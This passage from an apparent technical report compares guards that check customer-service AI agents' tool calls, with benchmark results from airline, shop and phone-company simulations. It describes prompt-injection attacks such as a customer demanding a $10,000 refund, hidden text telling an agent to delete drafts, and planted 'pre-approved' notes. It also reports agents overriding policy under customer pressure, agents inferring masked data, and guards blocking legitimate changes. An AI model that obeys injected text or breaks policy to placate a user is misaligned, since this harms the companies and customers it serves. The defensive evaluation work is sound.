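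Other developers use different formal languages. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Winston and colleagues that translates policies, with human guidance, into constraints for a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. The solver runs on every call. PCAS, later renamed FORGE, records which earlier events each action depended on and checks rules written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. According to Yu and colleagues, it raised the number of successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90. Those trials covered only six selected airline and shop tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how PCAS would perform on the full benchmark.

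NOMOS uses neither a solver nor proofs. Yu and colleagues argue that simple comparisons with the tools' descriptions catch all the structural defects they found, but they did not test NOMOS against PCAS or the solver-based system. Still, the examples so far suggest that a mistranslated rule is a greater risk to an airline than a program that applies a correct rule incorrectly.

### What happens after a refusal

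LeanGuard blocked every call its rules forbade, which follows from its design because the same rules define a forbidden call and decide which calls may run. It was less clear how the guard would affect the agents' work, so Sankar and colleagues tested this with two kinds of refusal. After a bare refusal, the model learned only that the call had not run. A refusal with feedback also included the rule that failed and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

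| Five Qwen models on τ²-bench | Unguarded | Guard, bare refusal | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success, all domains | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Shop | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Phone company | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| Conversations flagged by the AI judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |

The loss with bare refusals is hard to explain by chance (p = 0.007), while the loss with feedback could easily be noise (p = 0.21). Nearly all of the loss came from the shop. Sankar and colleagues had made some rules stricter than the benchmark's, and one of these applied only in the shop and stopped 158 calls, so part of the loss may come from that rule rather than from having a guard. The AI judge has faults, but it gives a less circular measure of safety than LeanGuard's own count, and it flagged about a third fewer conversations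 when the agents had a guard with feedback.

After most refusals, the customer's request could still be met. Of the 1,613 calls stopped by policy rules, only 153 asked for something the policy did not allow at all, and another 191 repeated an action the agent had already completed. The rest needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval or different values, and an agent that is told only that its call was refused has to guess which.

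Feedback made the guessing easier. Agents immediately repeated the identical call, and were refused again, after 30 percent of bare refusals but only 22 percent of refusals with feedback. Feedback also raised the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly from 5.5 to 9.1 percent, which is still low. A stronger model might make better use of the same feedback. Four of the five models had higher task success with feedback than with bare refusals. The largest model did worse, but mostly on tasks where it had never received a refusal, so feedback cannot have caused most of the decline.

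Sankar and colleagues also tried having the software correct refused calls that had unsuitable values. A search program tries nearby alternatives from a prepared list and returns one only if it can prove that the policy allows it. It found a valid alternative for 88 of 252 such calls, typically in two milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

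The program ran on recorded conversations after the tests had ended, so no agent received a repair. In 22 cases the agent later made the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging but doesn't show that repairs would cause success, because an agent that finds the right correction is probably doing well anyway. The program also relies on its author to say which edits preserve the customer's intention, but the most common repair would not suit a customer who asked for a refund to a new card because the old one no longer works.

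### Attacks, and the price of refusing every change

On DTap, the collection of attack tests, attacks were easier for the guard to stop, but it also interfered much more with harmless tasks. The success rate fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent for direct attacks, from 22.3 to 3.8 percent for hidden attacks, and from 53.1 to 12.5 percent for harmless tasks.

Both changes occurred because the read-only restriction described earlier for the telecom tasks applied in every domain, so it blocked both fraudulent transfers and bookings the user wanted. Of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed without the guard but failed with it, 810 needed a change that the session had no authority or approval for. Another 992 were medical tasks in which the guard refused to register the patient, so later steps had no patient to refer to. Excluding medical tasks, success on harmless tasks fell from 60.2 to 24.3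 percent.

These figures therefore reflect the behavior of a read-only agent more than LeanGuard's ability to tell good changes from bad ones. None of the 289 attacks that still succeeded involved a call that changed a record. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false policy claim or a request for card details, and a guard on tool calls can't block such text.

Yu and colleagues tested a less drastic set of rules on AgentDojo, another collection of hidden attacks. In their test, a personal banking agent reads its user's files and makes payments. One rule let the agent pay only people the user had named or previously paid. Attack success fell from 46.5 percent to zero, while success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent still diverted a payment to someone the user had paid before. The rule allows such payments, and the benchmark did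 not count them as successful attacks.

Some of the loss in success on harmless tasks is hard to avoid. When the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, the recipient's account number may appear only in that file, and the rule blocks the legitimate payment along with the attacker's. In another part of AgentDojo, where harmless tasks closely resemble the attacks, a guard of this kind lowered success on harmless tasks by up to 76 percentage points. AgentDojo has no policies, so the researchers wrote them, and they revised the banking policy once after seeing it obstruct harmless tasks. The small loss in banking is therefore a somewhat favourable estimate.

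### Limiting what a read call returns

All the guards above decide whether a call may run, but a permitted read call can still return too much. An agent that needs a booking's fare and purchase date may also receive a passport number or a note containing injected instructions. Once that text is in the model's context, the agent can repeat it or act on it.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, put a checkpoint between the agent and the company's systems. The checkpoint can refuse the agent's call, hold it or narrow the search. Before data returns to the agent, it can drop whole records, remove fields or mask text that matches a pattern, such as a password. The data's owner sets the maximum that any agent may see, and each agent's developer can only restrict access further. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which uses the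 same design in its own products.

Tests of the checkpoint used four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track projects and support requests. A run failed if protected data entered the model's context, if the final answer contained an exact protected value, or if a forbidden change went through. With six data-handling rules in the prompt, 57.6 percent of runs failed without the checkpoint and 0.2 percent failed with it.

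The rules in the prompt mostly affected what the agents wrote. They cut the share of final answers containing a protected value from 27.5 to 3.7 percent, but protected data still entered the context in 52.1 percent of runs, compared with 55.1 percent without the rules. Having a second model review the agent's messages before the user received them did not solve this either, because the agent had already read the data or made the change by then.

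Agents with the checkpoint did what the user asked in 60.9 percent of runs, compared with 79.1 percent without it. Part of that drop was intended, because the policy was supposed to refuse or hold the request in 12 of the 71 tasks. Millstone and colleagues also counted the runs that finished the permitted work without exposing anything, and that share rose from 22.0 to 58.9 percent with the checkpoint. Only five tasks tested requests that the checkpoint should have allowed unchanged, far too few to estimate how often it would interfere with ordinary customers' requests.

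Masking a value does not always keep it secret. In four runs, the agent worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the pattern of the company's other addresses. In another, it searched the hidden email field for fragments of text and reported how many records matched, which revealed part of what the field contained. Masking also depends on knowing what each field holds. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared the format of their results. Somebody would have to write a description of the format for each of the others and keep it up to date.

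Google's published design for a refund agent also puts checks on both sides of the model. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) imagine a customer whose $149 order arrived damaged and who tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. Their agent signs every database change with its own cryptographic key and runs any code it writes in a sealed environment without network access. A "semantic gateway" looks for card numbers and secret keys in text and checks refunds before they reach the database. The signature shows which agent made a change and whether anyone altered it afterwards. But an agent that obeyed the customer would sign the $10,000 refund too, so the gateway has to block it.

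The post reports no measurements, and its sample gateway is a demonstration unsuitable for a real shop. The refund check only searches the database command for the characters "149.00" and blocks the command if they are missing. A refund of $1,149.00, written as `1149.00`, would therefore pass. A refund of $134.10, after the kind of restocking deduction this agent is supposed to calculate, would be blocked with the message that it exceeds the order limit. Comparing the amount with the order's value in the database would fix both problems. The sample tests try only refunds of exactly $149 and $10,000, so the faulty check passes every test.

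## Guards that use a language model to read the conversation

Suppose an airline customer chooses a flight, the agent lists the details, and she says yes. The agent then calls `book_reservation` with her name, the flight and her card. If she had said she wanted to think about it overnight, a badly behaved agent could have sent exactly the same call. Only the second booking breaks the policy, but the calls and the airline's records are identical in both cases, so the difference appears only in the conversation.

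Kang and colleagues worked out how much accuracy a guard loses by ignoring the history, meaning the dialogue and the results of earlier lookups. Let A be the proposed call and H the history. Y is 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it does not, and p(H, A) is the probability that Y is 1, given both the history and the call. A guard that looks only at the call gives it a score g(A) between 0 and 1, and the guard's error is the squared difference between that score and Y. The lowest average error it can achieve is:

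$$\inf_g \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(A))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(H,A)\,(1-p(H,A))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(H,A)\mid A)\big]$$

𝔼 means an average over all calls. The first term on the right is the error that remains even for a guard with the full history, because some cases are unclear. The second term is the extra error from ignoring the history. Var(p(H, A) | A) is the variance of p among the histories that lead to the same call, so it is large when the same call is right after some histories and wrong after others.

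Suppose customers confirmed half of a set of identical booking calls. The history shows which half, so p is 1 for those calls and 0 for the rest, and the first term is zero. Every value of p is 0.5 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance, which equals the extra error, is 0.5² = 0.25. Without the history, the best a guard can do is give every call a score of 0.5. In practice it has to allow or refuse, so it either allows all the unconfirmed bookings or blocks all the confirmed ones. If customers had confirmed 90 percent of the calls, the extra error would be 0.09, and always allowing the call would be wrong one time in ten. For a rule such as the airline's limit of five passengers per booking, the extra error is zero because the passenger list is in the call.

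This is a standard decomposition from statistics, and how much it matters depends on how many rules involve the history. Kang and colleagues split the airline policy into 43 requirements and found 29 that a guard cannot check from the call alone. By the researchers' labels, 10 of the 29 need only a lookup in the company's records, such as whether a ticket is basic economy, and ToolGuard's code can do its own lookups. The other 19 depend at least partly on what the customer and the agent said, such as getting a "yes", asking whether the customer wants insurance, and finding out why she wants to cancel.

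### How PolicyGuard checks a call

PolicyGuard, built by Kang and colleagues, puts a second language model, the verifier, between the agent and the company's tools. The verifier runs once for every write call, so it does not run if the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way without calling the tool.

The verifier receives the proposed tool call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation so far, including tool results. For a booking, the checklist covers whether the agent searched for flights, whether it offered insurance and got an answer, and whether the customer confirmed after seeing a full summary. The verifier marks each item as met or not met, then gives a verdict of pass or block. Its instructions are to trust only values that appear in tool results, whatever the customer claims. The checklist is advisory, so the verifier can pass a call with an unmet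 item if the policy does not require that item in the situation.

If the verifier passes the call, the call runs. If the verifier blocks it, the agent receives an error message of one to three sentences stating what is missing and what to do next. An agent that omits the insurance offer would receive an instruction to offer insurance and then ask the customer to confirm. For the basic-economy ticket, the verifier can read the fare class and purchase date in the earlier lookup and compare the customer's reason for cancelling with what her insurance covers.

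GPT 5.4 wrote the checklists from the policy, and a model corrected them in a second pass. Kang and colleagues audited the corrected checklists by hand and found that they covered 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly. The checklists omitted the rule against changing cabin class after the customer has flown part of the trip, and they gave some passengers three free bags where the policy allows four. They also added requirements that are not in the policy. The verifier may catch these errors because the prompt includes the full policy, but it is not guaranteed to.

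### Results on the airline tasks

Kang and colleagues ran three agents on the 50 airline tasks without a guard, with ToolGuard and with PolicyGuard. Each agent attempted every task four times in each setup. The verifier always used the same model as the agent, so a weaker agent was never checked by a stronger model. The last two columns count the tasks on which all four attempts succeeded.

| Agent | Design | pass^4 | Refusal-required tasks (of 24) | Action-required tasks (of 26) |
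|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Unguarded | 0.46 | 18 | 5 |
| | ToolGuard | 0.52 | 21 | 5 |
| | PolicyGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Unguarded | 0.72 | 23 | 13 |
| | ToolGuard | 0.58 | 24 | 5 |
| | PolicyGuard | 0.78 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unguarded | 0.48 | 18 | 6 |
| | ToolGuard | 0.44 | 19 | 3 |
| | PolicyGuard | 0.60 | 24 | 6 |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse because it interfered with changes that customers were entitled to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already refused nearly everything it should have, so ToolGuard gained it only one task that required a refusal and lost it eight that required action. On the action-required tasks, ToolGuard refused 203 of Sonnet's 258 write calls, while PolicyGuard refused 93 of 255. Not all of these refusals were wrong, since an agent can propose a permitted change too early. ToolGuard returned a fixed error text with its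 refusals, and Kang and colleagues found that agents tended to retry blindly after receiving it. Gemini was less reliable at retrying, which may be why it lost tasks that GPT 5.4 did not.

ToolGuard's original tests could not have revealed this, because they contained only tasks that the agent had to refuse. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to ToolGuard. The guard code in Zwerdling and colleagues' published design receives the conversation, while the guards in this experiment did not, so they could not check whether a customer had said "yes". The results are also not evidence against written rules in general, since airline agents guarded by NOMOS, or by LeanGuard with feedback, did no worse than unguarded ones.

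PolicyGuard's gain came from more successful attempts and from more consistent success on the same tasks. The share of single attempts that succeeded rose by 7 percentage points with GPT 5.4 and by 3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Gemini, that share barely changed, from 70 percent unguarded to 69.5 percent guarded, but pass^4 rose by 12 points because the guarded agent's successes were more concentrated on tasks that it could complete every time.

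With only 50 tasks, these differences are uncertain. Across the three agents, there were 20 cases in which only the PolicyGuard version passed all four attempts at a task and 5 in which only the unguarded version did (p = 0.003). Because that count includes the same tasks for each agent, the p-value probably overstates the evidence a little. The split was 13 to 0 on refusal-required tasks and 7 to 5 on action-required tasks, so there is no evidence of a gain on the action-required ones. The 95 percent interval for the improvement in pass^4 is 2 to 24 points with GPT 5.4 and 0 to 26 with Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest improvement, so the researchers ran four more attempts per task. PolicyGuard raised its average success rate by 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5.

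PolicyGuard helped much less outside the airline. With GPT 5.4, pass^4 rose from 0.596 to 0.605 in the shop and from 0.193 to 0.202 at the phone company. Each gain is one task out of 114.

### Which parts of the design matter

Kang and colleagues tested whether the airline results could be explained simply by making the agent think twice. They returned each proposed write call to the agent, GPT 5.4, with the same policy and checklist, and asked it to review the call. Pass^4 rose from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the separate verifier. The verifier's larger improvement may come from giving the review to a model that has no part in the conversation. It cannot come from a better model, because the verifier was also GPT 5.4. The difference between the two methods is only four tasks, all of which required a refusal, and the researchers tried one wording of the review request with one agent.

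A version of the verifier that had only the policy, without the checklist, completed 26 percent of attempts at action-required tasks when it could read the whole conversation. When the researchers removed everything the customer and the agent had said, leaving only tool calls and results, it completed none of 104. The verifier had instructions to look for a "yes" and could no longer find one, so it let no legitimate changes through. Its record on refusals was slightly better than before.

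The experiment confirms that a guard with no access to the dialogue cannot enforce a consent rule selectively. If a developer leaves consent out of the rules, the guard will not block everything, but it will allow unconfirmed changes along with confirmed ones.

The checklist seems to matter too. When the verifier had the dialogue and the policy but no checklist, success was 26 percent, well below the unguarded agent's 43 percent. Adding the checklist raised it to 44 percent, roughly matching the unguarded agent. With the checklist but no policy, success fell to 29 percent, because every unmet item forced a refusal, whereas the full policy text let the verifier recognise items that did not apply. Over all the airline tasks, policy text alone raised pass^4 by only 2 points with each agent.

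### What the extra reading costs

Refusals make conversations longer. Conversations on action-required tasks had averaged 18 to 23 messages from the agent or the customer. PolicyGuard added 1.7 to 3.8 messages, and ToolGuard added 3.9 to 5.8. ToolGuard's larger increase is consistent with its less helpful error messages.

PolicyGuard is cheap, adding between 0.7 and 1.6 cents per conversation, based on the totals that Kang and colleagues report. The delay would bother customers more. The average task took 13 seconds longer with GPT 5.4, 19 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 45 with Gemini. A smaller verifier, GPT 5.4-mini, cut the typical wait for an approved call from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds, and the average task took hardly longer than without a guard. But it achieved only about half the improvement in Pass^4, which reached 0.52.

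When the small model was both agent and verifier, pass^4 rose from 0.20 to 0.36. The improvement was larger than with the full-sized model, presumably because a weaker agent makes more mistakes for a verifier to stop. With ToolGuard, the same small agent reached 0.32, but it did not succeed on all four attempts at any task that required an action.

### Guiding the whole procedure

A guard that acts before a write call cannot enforce a check that must come after it. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, counted the requirements that must follow the outcome of another required step, and found 27 of 50 at the simulated phone company, 2 of 43 at the airline and 1 of 28 in the shop. With an overdue bill, for example, the agent sends a payment request, waits for the customer to accept it, takes the payment, and then must check that the bill shows as paid before telling her so. At the phone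 company, the guard may also never run, because customers make many of the changes on their own handsets and the agent may complete the whole procedure without a write call.

PolicyGuide is the same team's attempt to fix this. Before deployment, GPT 5.4 turns the policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for counting as complete. The airline graph has 158 steps. The researchers checked the graphs against the policies by hand but did not edit the graphs. During a conversation, a verifier runs before the agent answers each customer message. For each open request, it moves past the completed steps to the first incomplete one, then sends the agent instructions for what to do next. A tool result must confirm any facts about eligibility, but the customer's own words are enough to establish consent. Ordinary code stores each request's position in the graph between messages, so the verifier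 doesn't have to work it out again from the transcript.

Suppose a customer asks for a particular flight from New York to Los Angeles and the agent tries to call the booking tool immediately. PolicyGuide first tells the agent to ask for her user ID, then to look up her profile. Later messages guide it through the flight search, payment, baggage, insurance and a summary for her to confirm. The software marks the booking call as authorised only after these steps.

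PolicyGuide blocks the first unauthorised write call after each customer message and sends the agent a correction, then allows any further write calls until the customer's next message. In tests on saved conversations, every unauthorised write that the researchers forced the agent to repeat went through, including ten in a row. An agent under PolicyGuide is therefore not fully guarded as this report uses the term. The conversation also continues without the verifier if it fails with an error. PolicyGuide's results show how well its advice works on agents that mostly follow it.

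| GPT 5.4, pass^4 | Unguarded | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | PolicyGuide minus PolicyGuard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 | +0.040 (−0.080 to +0.160) |
| Shop | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 | +0.009 (−0.096 to +0.114) |
| Phone company | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 | +0.412 (+0.298 to +0.526) |

Only the phone company's gain is clearly larger than chance, and it is very large. At the airline, PolicyGuide completed 9 of the 26 legitimate changes on all four attempts, compared with 5 for PolicyGuard, but fully passed only 22 of the 24 tasks that required a refusal, while PolicyGuard passed all 24. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two systems tied at 0.78 on the airline tasks. With Gemini, PolicyGuide scored 0.68 and PolicyGuard 0.60.

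The phone company's gain depended on combining the graph with the outside verifier. On a subset of 40 tasks, the unguarded agent's pass^4 was 0.250. Putting the graph in the agent's own prompt raised it to 0.325, and using a verifier that read the plain policy instead of the graph raised it to 0.350. The full system, with both the graph and the verifier, reached 0.675.

However, the verifier runs 7 to 11 times in a typical conversation and costs 34 to 56 cents, and the conversations took more than five times as long. The added cost and time could make sense for a phone company whose agents lead people through long repairs, but for a shop the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

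### Google's version

Google Cloud released a guard of this kind, called semantic governance policies, as a public preview in June 2026, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). An administrator writes rules in ordinary English, and a language model judges each call that the agent's model proposes. The judging model reads the rules as written, along with the user's request, the chat history, the list of tools and the proposed calls. Google Cloud's *Overview* emphasises that the service does not translate the rules into a policy language.

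The service checks that each call matches what the user asked for, and then that it complies with the rules. In one of Google's examples, a rule forbids automated refunds above $75, so the service would reject a refund of $89. A gateway between the agent and its model removes the rejected call and returns an explanation. The first check works even if nobody has written a rule. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes a finance agent that reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts. The service blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

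That first check may not suit an airline or shop. When a customer asks for a forbidden refund, the call matches her request and breaks only the company's rules. Administrators can turn the check off and rely on the rules alone.

Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, said the verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model, Help Net Security reports. She recommended using the service alongside other controls and starting with a dry run. A dry run logs every verdict and the judge's reasons but blocks nothing, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*. The wording of a rule can also change the outcome, so Google Cloud advises administrators to state exact limits rather than use phrases like "try to avoid".

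A customer-service team could easily miss two gaps. The service does not evaluate streamed responses, in which a model's output arrives piece by piece, so developers have to turn streaming off. The judge also bases its verdict only on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. If the agent never looked up the basic-economy ticket, the judge would have no purchase date to compare with the 24-hour limit. Google Cloud's overview gives no error rates. For a rule like the $75 limit, a company would do better to compare the two numbers in code, which gives the same answer every time.

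### A guard that can be wrong in the same way as the agent

All these systems use one fallible model to check another, and both read the same text, so both can make the same mistake. For example, the newsroom's AI manager and the shop agent it supervised both accepted the same forged board minutes. In the PolicyGuard experiments, the verifier and the agent were the same model, so they probably shared many weaknesses.

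Kang and colleagues read selected conversations and found verifier errors of both kinds. In one conversation, the agent claimed that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference, and the verifier passed the call although no tool result supported the claim. The booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In another, the verifier accepted a flight that did not exist on the requested date. The verifier missed both violations, and they caused no harm only because the booking system had its own checks.

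The false blocks came from reading the rules too literally. In one task, the customer confirmed a change and told the agent to go ahead, but Gemini blocked it because she had not said the word "yes". The unguarded agent completed that task in all four attempts, and the guarded agent completed it once. In another task, the verifier required a formal insurance offer for a customer who had already declined insurance, and successes fell from four to two.

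Deception made the verifier less reliable, but the guarded agent still did better than the unguarded one. In tests by Kang and colleagues, simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request or that they had already completed the required steps. The researchers also planted a note in lookup results saying that an administrator had pre-approved changes. On the 24 tasks that required the agent to refuse, PolicyGuard's pass^4 with GPT 5.4 fell from 1.00 to between 0.88 and 0.96, while the unguarded agent's was between 0.67 and 0.75. With the planted note, write calls reached the booking system in 2 of 96 guarded conversations and 11 of 96 unguarded ones.

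The planted note is the more worrying attack because the verifier relies mainly on an instruction to trust tool results over customers, and this lie arrived in a tool result. The note does not seem to have caused either of the two calls that got through, but the researchers acknowledge that the resistance they saw is specific to this text. They also did not adapt their attacks to the verifier, as a determined fraudster would. In a separate test for the PolicyGuide paper, Kang and colleagues used 20 airline tasks in which manipulative customers lied about their eligibility. The attacks succeeded in 20.0 percent of attempts against the unguarded agent, 12.5 percent against PolicyGuard and 8.7 percent against PolicyGuide.

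They reply that compiled rules also rest on interpretation, because a person or a model first had to decide what the policy meant. The phone-company rule on overdue bills, which was reversed, is an example of a mistake in that interpretation. A verifier with the original policy in its prompt at least has a chance of getting the meaning right.

The reply is fair, but it leaves out when the mistakes happen and who can exploit them. A backwards rule in code is wrong every time, so replaying old conversations can expose it before any customer encounters it, and a developer can then fix it permanently. A verifier interprets the policy anew for each call, and the customer can try to influence that interpretation. A story about a supervisor might sway the verifier, but it can't affect code that subtracts one date from another. PolicyGuard's checklist also contains a translation error, the wrong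 baggage allowance.

It makes sense, then, to have the model check only the rules that code can't. By Kang and colleagues' labels, code with access to the airline's records could check 24 of the 43 requirements, and checking the other 19 means reading the dialogue. LeanGuard already divides the work roughly this way. Its model can still be wrong about whether a customer agreed, but that mistake would not let anyone bypass the rule on who may cancel.

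## Showing the rule, warning, refusing or asking a person

When a guard detects a violation, it can refuse the call, or it can show the agent the rule and leave the choice to the model. It can also stop the call once and let a second attempt through, or ask a person, who may be the customer or a member of staff. It is hard to tell from comparisons between whole systems which of these works best, because the systems differ in their rules as well as in how they respond to violations.

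### One set of rules in four arrangements

Zhang and colleagues kept the rules fixed and changed only what happened when an agent was about to break one. They used the 16 airline rules that a model compiled from the τ²-bench policy. The agent was Qwen3-235B with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the same model played the customer. The agent attempted the 50 airline tasks twice under each condition, always with the policy in its prompt.

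In the unguarded arrangement, every call ran. In the "status shown" arrangement, every call also ran, but software added a note whenever the agent looked up a record. The note gave the booking's cabin, insurance and age, and listed the write tools that the rules already prohibited. An agent that looked up the basic-economy ticket would have read that cancellation was not allowed. In the "one warning" arrangement, a rule-breaking call did not run the first time. Instead, the agent received the rule, the reason and a statement that the identical call would run if sent again. In the "refusal" arrangement, a rule-breaking call never ran, however often the agent sent it.

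| Qwen3-235B, 100 conversations each | Unguarded | Status shown | One warning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Gain over unguarded (95% interval) | – | +0.13 (0.01 to 0.25) | +0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) | +0.15 (0.04 to 0.26) |
| pass^2 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Conversations with a write outside the reference solution | 54 | 38 | 44 | 35 |
| Rule-breaking writes that ran | 26 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

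Each treatment raised pass^1, but the three results are too close together to rank. They differ more clearly in the last row. The count under refusal is zero by design, as it was with LeanGuard, while the 4 and the 8 depended on what the model did with the information.

The notes worked surprisingly well. Only one of the four writes that got through was made despite a note stating plainly that the rules forbade it. For two others, the answer depended on the details of the request, according to the note, and the fourth broke a booking limit that the note did not cover. Some of the gain may have come from the notes giving the booking's age, which an unguarded agent had to work out from two dates.

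The agent received 30 warnings in 23 conversations. It repeated the call unchanged nine times, and eight of those calls ran and broke a rule. Six of those eight were cancellations that the policy did not allow. The agent typically gave in to pressure from the simulated customer. In one conversation, the customer claimed that a colleague had promised the cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the booking did not meet the policy and then wrote, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture." The warning gave the agent the information it needed, but the agent could still cancel the booking, so the customer still had a reason to argue.

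When the call was refused, arguing could not change the booking. In another task, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that met none of the airline's conditions, and the agent agreed and sent the cancellation call. The call was refused with a reason. The agent then explained the four grounds for cancelling and why none applied, and it passed the task.

Even with refusal, 35 of the 100 conversations included a write that did not match the reference solution. For example, the agent chose the wrong flight or payment method, or made an extra change that the rules allowed.

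These results give an airline little reason to prefer refusal to a well-written note if it only wants to raise its agent's success rate. Refusal is better for actions the airline can't undo, because a single customer who argues successfully can cost it a refund.

### How much the model's obedience matters

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a simulated purchasing project. A user asked the agent to carry out ten steps, such as choosing a vendor and placing the order, but requested them out of sequence and made changes along the way. The agent had to do each step once, and only after the steps it depended on. A run counted as a success only if the agent made no mistakes.

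Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38 percent of runs when it had only the conversation and 55 percent when it also had an accurate checklist. A direct instruction in each turn, such as "already done", raised success to 84 percent, and also refusing wrong actions raised it to 98 percent. With reasoning, the four rates were 80, 80, 88 and 95 percent, and the difference between the last two could have been due to chance.

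The models differed in how reliably they obeyed an instruction not to act. In a 15-step version of the purchasing project, Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 85.4 percent of these instructions, Qwen3-235B obeyed 94.8 percent without reasoning and 97.0 percent with it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all of them. A leading model would probably also repeat fewer calls after a warning than the airline agent did. But the simulated user in the purchasing project was cooperative, so the test doesn't show how reliably the models would obey when a customer wants the rule broken.

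### Why one agent gained and another did not

The same airline rules made no clear difference to the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller and newer model. Over 200 conversations in each arrangement, its pass^1 was 0.730 unguarded and 0.755 with refusal. The 95 percent interval for the difference was −0.045 to +0.100. Its pass^4 was slightly lower with refusal, at 0.520 compared with 0.560 unguarded.

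A guard can turn a failed conversation into a success only if the agent attempts something the rules forbid. Zhang and colleagues found such attempts in 24 percent of Qwen3-235B's unguarded conversations and 3.5 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's (7 of 200). Turning all seven into successes would have raised the smaller model's pass^1 by at most 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a test of this size. All 24 of the larger model's conversations with a forbidden attempt had ended in the wrong state, so it could gain up to 24 points, and it gained 15.

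The smaller model also made writes that weren't in the reference solution in 57 of the 200 unguarded conversations, usually because it put the wrong flight, payment or passenger details into a change that the customer was entitled to. A rule about who may change a booking doesn't catch errors in those details.

Model size does not explain the difference. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, attempted a forbidden write in 3 percent of conversations, compared with 24 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that four models are too few to separate the effects of size, generation and training. They also ran a live guard with only two of the four, so there is little direct evidence that a guard helps more when the attempt rate is higher, although a guard can only block writes that the agent attempts. An airline could measure its own agent's attempt rate with a dry run before deciding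 what to build.

The guard can still be useful when the rate is low. Without it, seven rule-breaking writes ran in the smaller model's 200 conversations, and with it none did. Seven wrongly cancelled tickets might matter to an airline even if the benchmark score barely changes.

The airline is also a favourable place to test this kind of guard. At the simulated phone company, Qwen3-235B made a write outside the reference solution in 54 percent of 114 conversations. All of these writes were permissible under the company's records, so eligibility rules would not have blocked any of them. In 49 conversations, the model switched on roaming that nobody had asked for.

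### When the rules are wrong

These results depend on a good set of rules. The 16 rules refused none of the 49 correct writes in the reference solutions for the airline tasks. When Zhang and colleagues had a model compile the same policy into rules again, the new set refused 10 of the 49. On an older version of the tasks, the new set refused 14 of 55 correct writes, compared with 1 for the original rules. It also passed only 28 of the 33 hand-written tests, while the original rules passed 32.

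An audit had improved the original set by adjusting two rules, but this explains little of the gap. Most of the excess came from a stricter reading of the basic-economy rules. An airline could follow the same procedure twice and get a guard that blocks a fifth of the correct changes the second time, though two compilations are too few to show how much the results vary in general.

This kind of error does more harm when the guard is strong. Zhang and colleagues also tried PM-Bench, a simulated week in which an agent has to carry out errands when the right cue appears. The guard relied on a model to judge from free text whether a cue had appeared. Scores combined how many due errands the agent picked with how many of its picks were due. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 on its own, 0.72 when it could read a record of its errands, and 0.55 when the guard refused any errand that the judging model had not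 recognised as due. The guard refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct. With that error rate it was bound to do harm, although the exact scores mean little because all the runs used the same simulated week.

For rules that fail their tests, Zhang and colleagues suggest warning instead of refusing. This limits the damage from a false block, but it returns the decision to the model, which may be under pressure from the customer. For some decisions, it makes more sense to ask a person.

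### What a customer's "yes" has to cover

Asking the customer only helps with decisions that are hers to make, such as whether she wants a flight change and is willing to pay for it. She can't waive the airline's cancellation rules. The customer with the basic-economy ticket would confirm the cancellation if asked, but only the airline's staff could make an exception for her.

When the decision is the customer's, her confirmation has to apply to one particular call, including the amount, and expire once the agent uses it, as in LeanGuard. Otherwise, if she agrees to move her flight for $40, the agent could treat that "yes" as permission to pay $90 after the fare rises, or to add a checked bag.

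The summary a user reads before approving an action can also be wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approval screens, cites research in which the action a user approved differed from the action that ran. This could happen if the agent writes the summary, since it may describe a $40 change and then send a call for $90. A safer design would use ordinary code to build the summary from the call's arguments, store those arguments with the user's answer, and ask again if the agent later sends anything different.

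The same paper points out that the details of an action may not include the information a person needs. A confirmation screen for a cancellation might correctly name the reservation but leave out that the customer will get no refund.

### How personal agents ask before buying

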